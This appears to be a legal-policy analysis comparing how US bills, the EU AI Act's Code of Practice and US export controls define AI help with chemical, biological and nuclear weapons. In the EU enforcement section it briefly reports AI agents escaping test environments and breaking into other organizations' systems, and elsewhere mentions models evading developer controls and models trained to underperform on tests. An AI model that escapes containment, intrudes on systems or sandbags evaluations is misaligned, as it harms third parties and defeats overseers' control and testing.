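The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. Obernolte and Trahan released it in June. Its definition has the same numerical thresholds, but the harm must occur "as a result of a frontier model" giving help that is not publicly available with a CBRN weapon. The definition omits the words "materially contribute" and "single incident" and does not mention cyber weapons.

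The June draft omitted the words "single incident", so it could have counted together six chemical attacks that each seriously injured 12 people. The July bill restored California's wording and probably excludes them. The June draft may have been narrower on causation. If the user in the test case would have succeeded a few years later without the model, a court could decide that the attack was not the "result" of the model's help, even though the model contributed to it.

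The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the June draft lists "CBRN uplift" among the risks that evaluators would assess. The definition of "catastrophic risk" does not require a comparison of what people can do with and without the model. According to the same document, the draft would have let the Secretary of Commerce update "key statutory definitions" by regulation. The July bill lets Commerce raise the compute and money thresholds but not change the definition of "catastrophic risk", so only Congress could correct a mistake in its weapons clause.

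### The Latta amendment

In June, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an amendment that would protect companies from antitrust law when they share information about certain AI risks (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). These risks include AI's potential to "substantially facilitate the development or deployment" of a CBRN weapon or an offensive cyber weapon. Competitors could also agree to delay or limit a model's release if they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission.

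"Facilitate" means "make easier", so this wording describes uplift better than "contribute" does. It is close to the 2023 executive order's "substantially lowering the barrier of entry", but doesn't mention non-experts. It sets no minimum number of casualties and doesn't exclude public information. If the model in the test case saved its user a year, the help would probably count even though every fact was public.

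Companies can more easily accept a broad definition here because it permits them to cooperate and imposes no duty. But competitors could cite a vague weapons risk as a pretext for jointly holding back products. The amendment partly addresses this by requiring a company that claims the exemption to prove that it acted in good faith and only for a permitted purpose.

### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

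Anthropic had also been circulating a bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would allow the government to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. By that account, helping people make chemical or nuclear weapons would not be grounds for blocking a model.

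Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies". A strict test protects companies from a government that blocks products for political reasons, but a requirement of imminent harm is better suited to an attack already in preparation than to a decision about whether to release a model.

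Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. Cruz has mentioned biological and nuclear threats. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell how much help from a model would count as a contribution to harm, or what that help would be compared with.

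Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, so the July wording may change. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for AI safety legislation, which contains no statutory definitions. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

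### Preemption of the state definitions

Most of these proposals would preempt, or override, state laws. The table gives each proposal's effect on state law and its latest known stage.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | overrides laws on developing models, for three years | discussion draft, June |
| FRONTIER Act | overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date | introduced in July, updated text promised in November |
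| Latta amendment | no preemption of state AI safety laws | submitted to the House Rules Committee in June |
| Anthropic's draft | overrides some state laws | published by Politico in October |
| Senate draft | overrides state AI laws, according to press reports | under negotiation in September, no public text |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer's plan | no bill text yet | outline, November |

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

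The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas listed in the table. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The definition these laws share would then apply to very little. California's separate definition for protecting employees who report dangers would probably still apply, because such protection is not one of the three areas.

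The word "new" could leave existing state laws in force. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the bill, describes the clause as preventing states from passing new laws. If that is right, California could argue that SB 53 stays in force because its obligations already exist. The sponsors' summary indicates that they meant the clause to override existing laws too, but the summary is not part of the bill.

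The bill's preemption clause covers disclosure, auditing and reporting, none of which clearly includes a ban on dangerous releases. A state might therefore lose its transparency law and still be free to pass a ban like the one New York dropped. The clause's wording supports this reading, though a developer would object that the bill was supposed to create a single national system.

The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road". Supporters can also point to what states would get in return. The FRONTIER Act adds licensed evaluators and emergency orders, which the state laws lack, and state attorneys general could enforce its transparency rules. Ordinary negligence law would still apply, because the bill preserves laws that do not target AI developers.

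Critics object to giving up existing laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls displacing named state laws "a bold bet" when the federal version might not survive review. The loss could also be permanent, because the July bill sets no end date for preemption. The June draft would have ended preemption after three years, which Trahan's office presented as a way to keep Congress engaged.

Preemption would eliminate little variation among state definitions now, since California, New York and Illinois already use nearly the same one. It would matter more if that definition turned out to be wrong. For example, if a court decided that help from a rival model counts as publicly available, California could not respond by enforcing its own stricter definition in areas the federal law preempted.

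## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union already has a single set of rules for the most capable AI models across its whole market, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want for the United States. Its 2024 AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states. The Act defines a broad category of large-scale risk, and a separate Code of Practice explains how that category applies to weapons.

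### How the Act defines systemic risk

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models fall on providers of models "with systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Article 3 defines systemic risk in terms of "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

A systemic risk must be specific to those capabilities. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model.

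This wording fits a flaw that thousands of products inherit from one model better than it fits a single attack. In the test case, one user got help from one model, so a lawyer could argue that nothing spread. But every product built on the model might be able to give the same help, even if only one person misused it. Recital 110 supports this broader reading because it lists, among its examples of systemic risk, the ways a model can lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using CBRN weapons. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but impose no duties.

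The words "specific to" supply a rough baseline. If a small, old model gives the same help as a new one, the new model's provider could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. The provider could not make this argument by citing an equally advanced rival, because the definition covers capabilities that match those of the best models as well as those that exceed them. Two leading companies therefore can't each avoid the definition by pointing to the other's model, as they might under the FRONTIER Act. The drawback is that the most advanced models keep improving, so a model whose abilities stay the same will eventually fall behind them while remaining just as useful to an attacker.

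Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider can contest this classification by showing that the model's particular characteristics keep it from posing systemic risks. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

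According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the EU's threshold covered every frontier model at the time. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, but the EU presumes it has high-impact capabilities.

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
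- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties mainly require assessment in advance. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, so a tiny chance of an enormous attack can count. The Act gives no formula for combining the two. It is unclear whether such a chance would count as a "serious" risk under the 2023 executive order or a "material" risk under SB 53.

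### The Code's definition for weapons

Article 55 leaves open what a provider must test for and when a risk is too high. The Commission appointed independent experts to fill in these details in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which it published on July 10, 2025. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the provisions on weapons.

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter lists four risks that every company following it must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The CBRN risk is that a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for people who want to cause harm, or "significantly increasing the potential impact" of what they do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

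The first phrase covers people who could not otherwise attempt an attack, and the second covers people who could. Suppose a trained chemist could already carry out an attack that would injure 20 people, and a model's advice would raise the number to 200. The model would not lower any barrier for the chemist, but it would increase the potential impact tenfold. The weapons example in the 2023 executive order mentioned only non-experts, so it would not have covered this case.

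SB 1047 also used the verb "enable", which a court might have limited to attacks that could not have happened without the model. The Code's wording about lowering barriers is hard to read that way, because lowering a barrier also helps people who would eventually have overcome it. Even if the user in the test case could have succeeded without the model after three more years, the model's help could still count.

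The definition sets no minimum number of casualties and does not require them to come from a single incident. A provider can't leave a finding out of its assessment on the grounds that each likely attack would injure only 12 people. The word "accidents" extends the definition to users who mean no harm, such as a researcher who releases something dangerous after following a model's bad advice. The definition also doesn't exclude publicly available information, but it still matters whether the same help is available elsewhere, because a model does little to lower barriers if a search engine already provides that help.

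### Who decides what "significantly" means

The Code does not define "significantly", and a statistical test can't supply the meaning. Suppose 8 of 20 people complete a harmless stand-in task with a model's help, and 5 of 20 complete it without. The difference is not statistically significant, because chance could easily explain it. With 800 of 2,000 against 500 of 2,000, the success rates are the same as in the smaller trial, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Neither result shows whether the model has made an attack significantly easier. That depends on how much the task resembles the hard parts of making a weapon, and on how large an increase people should tolerate.

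The provider has to make this judgement first. It starts by writing scenarios of how a harm could come about. It then gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as scientific literature and the abilities of other models on the market. This information could serve as a baseline, though the Code does not require a particular one. Next, the provider tests the model and estimates how probable and severe the harm would be. The Code lists human uplift studies among the possible tests but does not require them.

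The provider compares the results with its own risk tiers. For CBRN risks, it must define measurable tiers based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A template by the evaluation group METR, based on an earlier draft of the Code, gives an example for cyberattacks. A model falls in the template's unacceptable tier if it can, on its own, carry out the kind of attacks associated with states, at no more than the cost of hiring human experts.

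Two companies could set very different tiers for weapons. One might set its tier at a model that halves the time a science graduate needs to plan an attack, and another at a model that enables a complete beginner to carry out every step. The model in the test case might reach the first company's tier but fall well short of the second's.

SB 53 leaves companies the same choice, but the Code puts more conditions on it. A provider must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and give an unredacted copy of its framework to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It must also add a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. Suppose a tier begins at a test score of 50 and a model scores 46. If the company's earlier tests gave scores a tenth too low, the true score would be about 51, and the company should treat the model as having reached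 the tier.

The provider can still release a model that reaches a tier, because it can add safeguards and assess the risk again. But it commits not to continue development, release or use unless it finds the risks acceptable. This resembles the deployment ban that New York dropped, except that the provider decides what is acceptable, at least until the Commission objects.

### Forecasting the next tier

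Providers must also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have reached so far. The estimate lets them prepare safeguards in time and may give regulators advance warning of a dangerous ability.

Companies that sign the Code discuss such questions in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. At its third meeting, in March 2026, participants considered combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The Code allows this, and a combined forecast could reveal a trend that one company had missed.

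However, the estimates are hard to combine because each company defines its own tiers. If one company expects to reach its third tier in 2027 and another in 2029, they may simply define that tier differently, rather than disagree about how AI will progress. To combine their estimates, the companies would have to agree on some common tiers, or at least forecast the same test result.

Forecasts and laboratory tests can both be wrong about what people will do with a model. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the taskforce's fourth meeting, on July 17, dealt with using information about real-world use in risk assessments. Data from thousands of users may show how well a model teaches chemistry, but a regulator can't wait for enough attacks to measure how well it helps attackers build weapons.

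### Testing and outside evaluators

A weak test can make a capable model look safe. The Code therefore requires testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a scenario's likely misusers realistically could. If the scenario involves a well-funded group that can fine-tune models, the testers should fine-tune the model too. To match the user in the test case, testers might only need to question the model patiently.

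The Code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios and lets the provider choose them. That choice affects the result, because a provider that considered only unskilled attackers could run every required test and still learn little about skilled ones.

Outside evaluators are a check on such choices. The Code requires independent evaluations before release, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exceptions. A provider does not need them if its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable in a young field, but it removes the check when qualified evaluators are hardest to find.

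After release, the provider must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing the version with the fewest safeguards shows what an attacker could do after getting past them. The provider's report to the AI Office must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. The report therefore covers the model both without safeguards, which mattered under the 2023 executive order, and with them, which matters under SB 53.

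Evaluators need some independence to publish unfavorable findings. If they follow basic rules, the provider can't retaliate against them and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Repeating every test for a slightly changed model would waste time and money, so the Code lets a provider compare the model with a "safe reference model", usually one of its own earlier models. The reference model must either have passed the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The provider must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

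The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions. The provider must not foresee a materially different scenario for the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that suggests a material increase in risk. Because each risk is compared separately, a model could pass for CBRN risk and fail for cyberattacks.

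A provider that relies on the rule must justify this in its report, but it is exempt from outside evaluation for that risk. The provider must still do its own assessment of the new model, so that model can apparently become the reference for the next one.

Risk could then grow through small increases. Suppose a provider treats a 3% rise in a test score as minor and releases ten successors to a model, each scoring 3% higher than the last. The tenth would score about 34% higher than the original (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34), yet an outsider might never have evaluated any of the ten for that risk. NTIA's marginal-risk test for open-weight models had the same weakness.

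The risk tiers limit this growth because they stay fixed when a new model replaces an old one. A provider should notice when scores approach the next tier, and should act early because of the safety margin. But this depends on the provider's own tests, and outside evaluators are supposed to catch mistakes in those tests. A better rule would require comparing each new model with the last one that outside evaluators had assessed. Small changes would still get a quick review, but a series of them would eventually require a full review.

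The Code's security commitments, which address theft, do not cover a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This exemption makes sense if a thief could download a better model for free. But it does not specify which capabilities to compare, and a model that is worse in general could still be better at biology.

### Vague terms and the case for them

Meta, which had released several leading open-weight models, refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about legal uncertainty has some force, because "significantly", "acceptable" and "appropriate" are all open to dispute. A company may learn that its tiers were too high only after it has spent heavily on training a model.

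The second complaint is weaker when applied to weapons, because recital 110 already mentions lower barriers to weapons and Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. It is more persuasive on details such as free access for outside evaluators, which Article 55 does not expressly require.

Another objection is that broad terms burden companies whose models pose little risk. As computing gets cheaper, more models will exceed 10^25 operations, and any of their providers that have signed the Code will have to assess all four listed risks. Under the Code, the effort should be proportionate to the risk, which should reduce the paperwork, but a provider must first do enough work to show that the risk is low.

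Samwald and colleagues defend adaptable terms because AI develops quickly and the best safety methods are still uncertain. They want people to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. They also accept other methods if a provider can show that these work at least as well. In the third draft, which the European Commission (2025) published in March, the drafters dropped the fixed performance indicators they had considered and strengthened the reporting duties instead.

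The Code of Practice uses flexible terms instead of fixed numbers for good reason. If a code written in 2024 had defined a dangerous model by its score on one test, every new model, including harmless ones, might have passed that score by 2026. Developers could also have trained their models to do badly on that test without making them any safer. A regulator that can question companies and reply to their reports can make flexible terms more precise over time. But flexible terms make it harder for the Commission to fine a company for a judgement made two years earlier, since the company can argue that its reading was reasonable at the time.

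### Who signed, and what signing means

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies and organizations that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list does not include Meta or DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three Chinese developers of widely used open-weight models.

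The AI Act also binds companies that have not signed the Code if they put models on the EU market. They must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements, and could argue for a narrower idea of CBRN risk than the Code's. For signatories, the Commission and a board of member states' representatives have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. It is not conclusive proof, so a signatory that set an absurdly high risk tier could not assume that signing would protect it.

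Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence, so the Commission would have to show that a provider broke the Act, for example by failing to assess or mitigate a systemic risk. The parties might therefore dispute first whether a model significantly lowered a barrier, and then whether the provider's precautions were adequate under Article 55. A company that changes another company's model may also become a provider, under separate rules. People injured in an attack would have to rely on other law, such as the EU's product liability rules.

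### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself and require providers to reduce risks. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled without showing that a catastrophe is imminent, which the US government would have to show under the FRONTIER Act.

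In July, the Commission adopted procedural rules for these cases, including rules on its access to models for evaluation (Sorainen, 2026). It may not have enough staff to use its powers fully. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and employees of AI companies can report suspected violations through a confidential tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

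The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented the theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The answers should show how companies apply some of the Code's vaguest terms, but the Commission may not publish the answers.

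In October, the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. These cases concern models acting on their own, so they may not clarify how much help with a weapon is too much.

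The EU AI Act leaves room for dispute about when a provider's duties begin. It exempts research activities, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts have also questioned how far the Commission's powers extend. The same dispute would arise if an employee used an unreleased model to plan a chemical attack. The Code commits signatories to managing risks throughout development, and Article 55 of the Act also mentions risks from development. But if a court decided that the research exemption covered the model, the Code could not override the exemption.

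## Export controls on weapons technology

US export law regulated help with weapons for decades before chatbots existed. It treats knowledge as something a person can export, so an American may need a government licence to send a blueprint abroad or to explain it to a foreign visitor. The controls mostly exempt public information, but they often still cover assistance based on it. The model in the test case gave that kind of assistance when it arranged published facts and corrected its user's mistake.

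Most of the rules are in two sets of regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover goods with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the military items on the US Munitions List, including certain chemical and biological agents.

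### Information under the EAR

The EAR regulate knowledge as "technology". *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), gives the definition as "information necessary for" developing, producing, using or repairing an item, among other activities. The information can take any form, so a conversation can transfer technology just as a drawing can.

Most of the controls are narrower than this. According to the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, they apply to technology "required" for items on the Commerce Control List. The regulations define required technology as only the part "peculiarly responsible" for the performance, characteristics or functions that put the item on the list. If a machine tool is listed because of its precision, the method for achieving that precision is required technology, but the instructions for wiring its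 plug are not. Most of the background science that a beginner needs would not be required technology either, however much it helped.

The EAR also exclude "published" information. eCFR's *Published*, the current text in the government's online edition of its regulations, defines information as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Information in open libraries, on public websites or in subscriptions that anyone can buy qualifies. So does a manuscript sent to a journal, if the author intends the information to become public on acceptance. The exclusion therefore applies equally to a bestselling textbook and to a dissertation held in one open library, which a novice might never find.

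Files for making guns are one exception to the exclusion for published information. Export controls still apply to a file posted online if someone can load it directly into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to produce a firearm or its frame or receiver. A written description of the same part would normally count as published information. The difference seems to be how much skill the user still needs, which is close to the idea of uplift, but the exception applies only to firearms.

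A separate exclusion protects fundamental research. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes such technology from export controls if it "is intended to be published". This covers what researchers produce but not everything they use, so a university team that borrows a controlled blueprint from a company may be free to share its results but not the blueprint. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also excludes what an academic institution teaches in a catalog course or the associated teaching laboratory.

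Published information can fall outside the EAR even if the author had no right to publish it. An official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) concerned a researcher whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. The requirement did not affect the information's status under the EAR, though a researcher who ignored it could face penalties under other laws.

### Information under the ITAR

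The corresponding term in the ITAR is "technical data", which eCFR's *Technical data* defines mainly as information "required for the design, development, production, manufacture, assembly, operation" or upkeep of defense articles (items on the Munitions List). The definition excludes general principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities" and information in the public domain. Under eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, Americans generally need a licence to disclose technical data to a foreign person, even in conversation.

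The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* lists the ways information can become public, including through bookshops, libraries, patent offices and open conferences in the United States. The list does not mention the internet, but it covers public release "in any form" if the responsible government agency has approved it. If an engineer posts a weapon drawing on a personal website without approval, the drawing is published under the EAR but may still be technical data under the ITAR.

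The ITAR's exclusion for fundamental research covers only research at accredited US institutions of higher learning, and a university can lose it by accepting restrictions on publication. The researcher with the Energy Department grant might therefore get a different answer under the ITAR.

An AI developer would struggle to apply the ITAR's test to text collected from the web, since a web page rarely shows whether an agency approved its release. The EAR's test is easier to apply, but it would exempt a dangerous document as soon as anyone posted it.

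### Assistance that uses only public information

The ITAR regulate a "defense service" separately from technical data. eCFR's *Defense service* defines the term to include "the furnishing of assistance (including training) to foreign persons" in designing, making, repairing or using defense articles. The assistance can take place in the United States or abroad. The definition also covers military training of foreign forces, regular or irregular.

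Section 124.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services* requires approval for such assistance "whether or not technical data is to be disclosed or used". Its example is a service in which the American relies only on public-domain information. Brown University's *Defense Services* accordingly warns its faculty that they could provide a defense service by training a foreign military unit with published research.

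This distinction is sensible because published facts are available to everyone, while a skilled helper's time and judgement are not. The staff of a foreign weapons programme may have read every relevant paper and still be unable to explain why their latest test failed. Requiring a licence for the papers would achieve little, but requiring one for the help might keep the programme from overcoming the failure.

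In 2024 the State Department proposed a new definition of "defense service", according to the Federal Register. One aim was to cover activities that give foreigners "a critical military or intelligence advantage" but were not already controlled. The old definition was still in force in June 2026.

The EAR have their own rule on assistance, section 744.6. According to BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), a 2018 statute directs the president to control Americans' activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The current text of section 744.6, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, forbids a US person to "support" certain weapons work without a licence. The ban covers chemical and biological weapons work "in or by any country or destination worldwide", but its coverage of nuclear weapons and missile work depends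 on the country.

Under section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), "support" includes performing any contract, service or employment "you know may assist or benefit" the weapons work. The "may assist" standard is easy to meet, but the helper must know that the help may have this effect. The section's exclusion for published information applies only to its separate restrictions on making advanced computer chips. The section regulates what a person does for a weapons project as well as the information they use, although a lawyer could argue that published information is outside the EAR altogether.

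Officials must refuse a licence to support such a project if the support "would make a material contribution" to it. SB 53 uses almost the same phrase. The phrase was already in an older version of section 744.6 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons*, last amended in 2005. Neither version of the section explains how large a contribution must be to count as material.

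The two laws use the word "material" for different purposes, however. Under section 744.6, even minor help may need a licence, and materiality determines when officials must refuse one. Under SB 53, a contribution that isn't material falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk. A court could reasonably set a lower bar for materiality in SB 53 than an export official would, because SB 53 has no weaker rule for help that falls below that bar.

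### A paper, an explanation and a correction

Suppose an American chemist publishes a journal article relevant to making a chemical weapon on the Munitions List. A foreign reader tells the chemist about a project to make the weapon and asks for a private explanation of the article, which the chemist gives. When the reader's first attempt fails, the chemist visits the laboratory and corrects the work.

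| Act | Controls on information | ITAR rule on defense services | EAR rule on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the article | do not apply once the article is public | probably does not apply, because the chemist is not assisting anyone in particular | probably does not apply if the chemist knows of no weapons project it may assist |
| Explaining it privately | apply only if the chemist adds controlled details that are not public | applies, even if every fact was in the article | could apply, because the chemist knows the purpose |
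| Correcting the reader's work | apply only to controlled details that are not public | applies | could apply, for the same reason |

Section 744.6 gives way where another department already requires a licence, so the State Department's rule would normally govern the explanation and the correction.

The result depends on the reader's nationality and on what the reader is doing. If the reader were a foreign student who was curious about the article and was not making anything, the chemist could probably give the same explanation without a licence. If the reader were an American, the ITAR's rule on assistance to foreign persons would not apply, but section 744.6 might, since its ban on supporting chemical weapons does not mention the recipient's nationality.

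In the test case, the model's arrangement of published facts resembles the chemist's explanation, and its answer about the failed attempt resembles the visit to the laboratory. If these rules applied to the developer, showing that every fact was public would not be a sufficient defence. That defence is more likely to succeed under AI statutes that exclude public information and have no separate rule for assistance.

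### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, BIS applied export law directly to AI models. Its AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List for the weights of the most advanced models. Developers would have needed permission to send these weights abroad, with an exception for many transfers to companies from listed countries. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the control also extended to weights produced abroad with certain advanced chips and to fine-tuned versions.

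The rule treated published weights much as the EAR treat published information. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the rule did not control open-weight models. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign laboratory, but not to publish them worldwide. This makes sense if the government mainly wants to keep a rival from gaining an advantage over everyone else, but much less if it fears that a terrorist will use the model.

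Published models also affected which closed models the rule controlled. The rule exempted any model that took less compute to train than the most advanced published model, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes. If that published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, even though it exceeded the rule's basic threshold of 10^26.

The exemption accounts for what is already available more simply than the FRONTIER Act's wording does, because companies would only have to compare two compute figures. But compute does not measure uplift, so the exemption could remove control over a dangerous ability that nobody had yet published.

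The rule also dealt more with copies of a model than with its answers. Its conditions for approved foreign data centres did not prohibit the centres from offering access to models through an API, which lets other software send questions to a model and receive its answers. A foreign user could therefore have obtained weapons advice from a model without receiving its weights.

The Commerce Department never enforced the control. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on May 13 the department announced that it would not enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. Commerce had announced the rule's rescission but had not completed the procedure for it.

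The US Commerce Department formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in late 2026 (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that give companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes remote access to significant computing power. Export law can therefore apply to a service used over the internet, but this rule covers access to computing power, not the advice a model gives.

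### How well export law fits a chatbot

A model's answer could meet the EAR's definition of technology, which does not depend on who or what wrote the information. If an American company's model sent a foreign user unpublished technology required for a listed item, the transfer would closely resemble an engineer emailing it. The company would have a weak argument that the answer was published because anyone can buy a subscription to the model, since the model wrote the answer for one person, while a journal's subscribers all receive the same article. With an open-weight model, the user produces the answer on their own computer, so the developer transfers nothing when the user asks the question.

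The rules on assistance describe a chatbot's help better than the rules on information do, but they are hard to apply to an AI company. Help counts as a defense service only if the recipient is foreign, and a company may not know its users' citizenship. If the user in the test case is an American planning an attack at home, the ITAR's rule does not apply. There is no good reason for a law about mass-casualty harm to treat that user differently from a foreigner who asks the same questions.

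The licensing procedure fits AI even less well. An American who wants to provide a defense service must submit a proposed agreement that describes the assistance, its duration and the countries involved. An AI company cannot describe millions of future conversations, and no official could review them all. A company can train its model to refuse some requests, which has the same practical effect as denying a license, but the company then makes the decision that export law gives to the government.

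Exporters can check a list of controlled items to learn in advance what needs a licence, which is an advantage over the AI statutes. But a list can become outdated, and a model might help with a weapon or method that isn't on it. Section 744.6 avoids this problem because it is based on the purpose of the work, but it also depends on what the helper knows. A developer usually hasn't read the conversation in which its model gives advice, so it knows less about what the user is making than a chemist giving the same advice in a laboratory.

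The EAR defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a developer could not safely ignore a warning from its own monitoring system. It is less clear whether a developer "knows" that its service may assist a weapons project if it only expects a few of its hundreds of millions of users to attempt one. A court would probably require more specific knowledge, since a telephone company could make the same prediction about its customers.

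Export controls on knowledge also raise objections under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A licence requirement forces people to get the government's permission before speaking, and US courts are especially suspicious of such rules. In United States v. Edler Industries (1978), a federal appeals court interpreted the arms export law narrowly, partly to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment. Under that interpretation, exporting information with both peaceful and military uses violated the law only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended a prohibited use. An AI developer could ask a court to apply the same limit.

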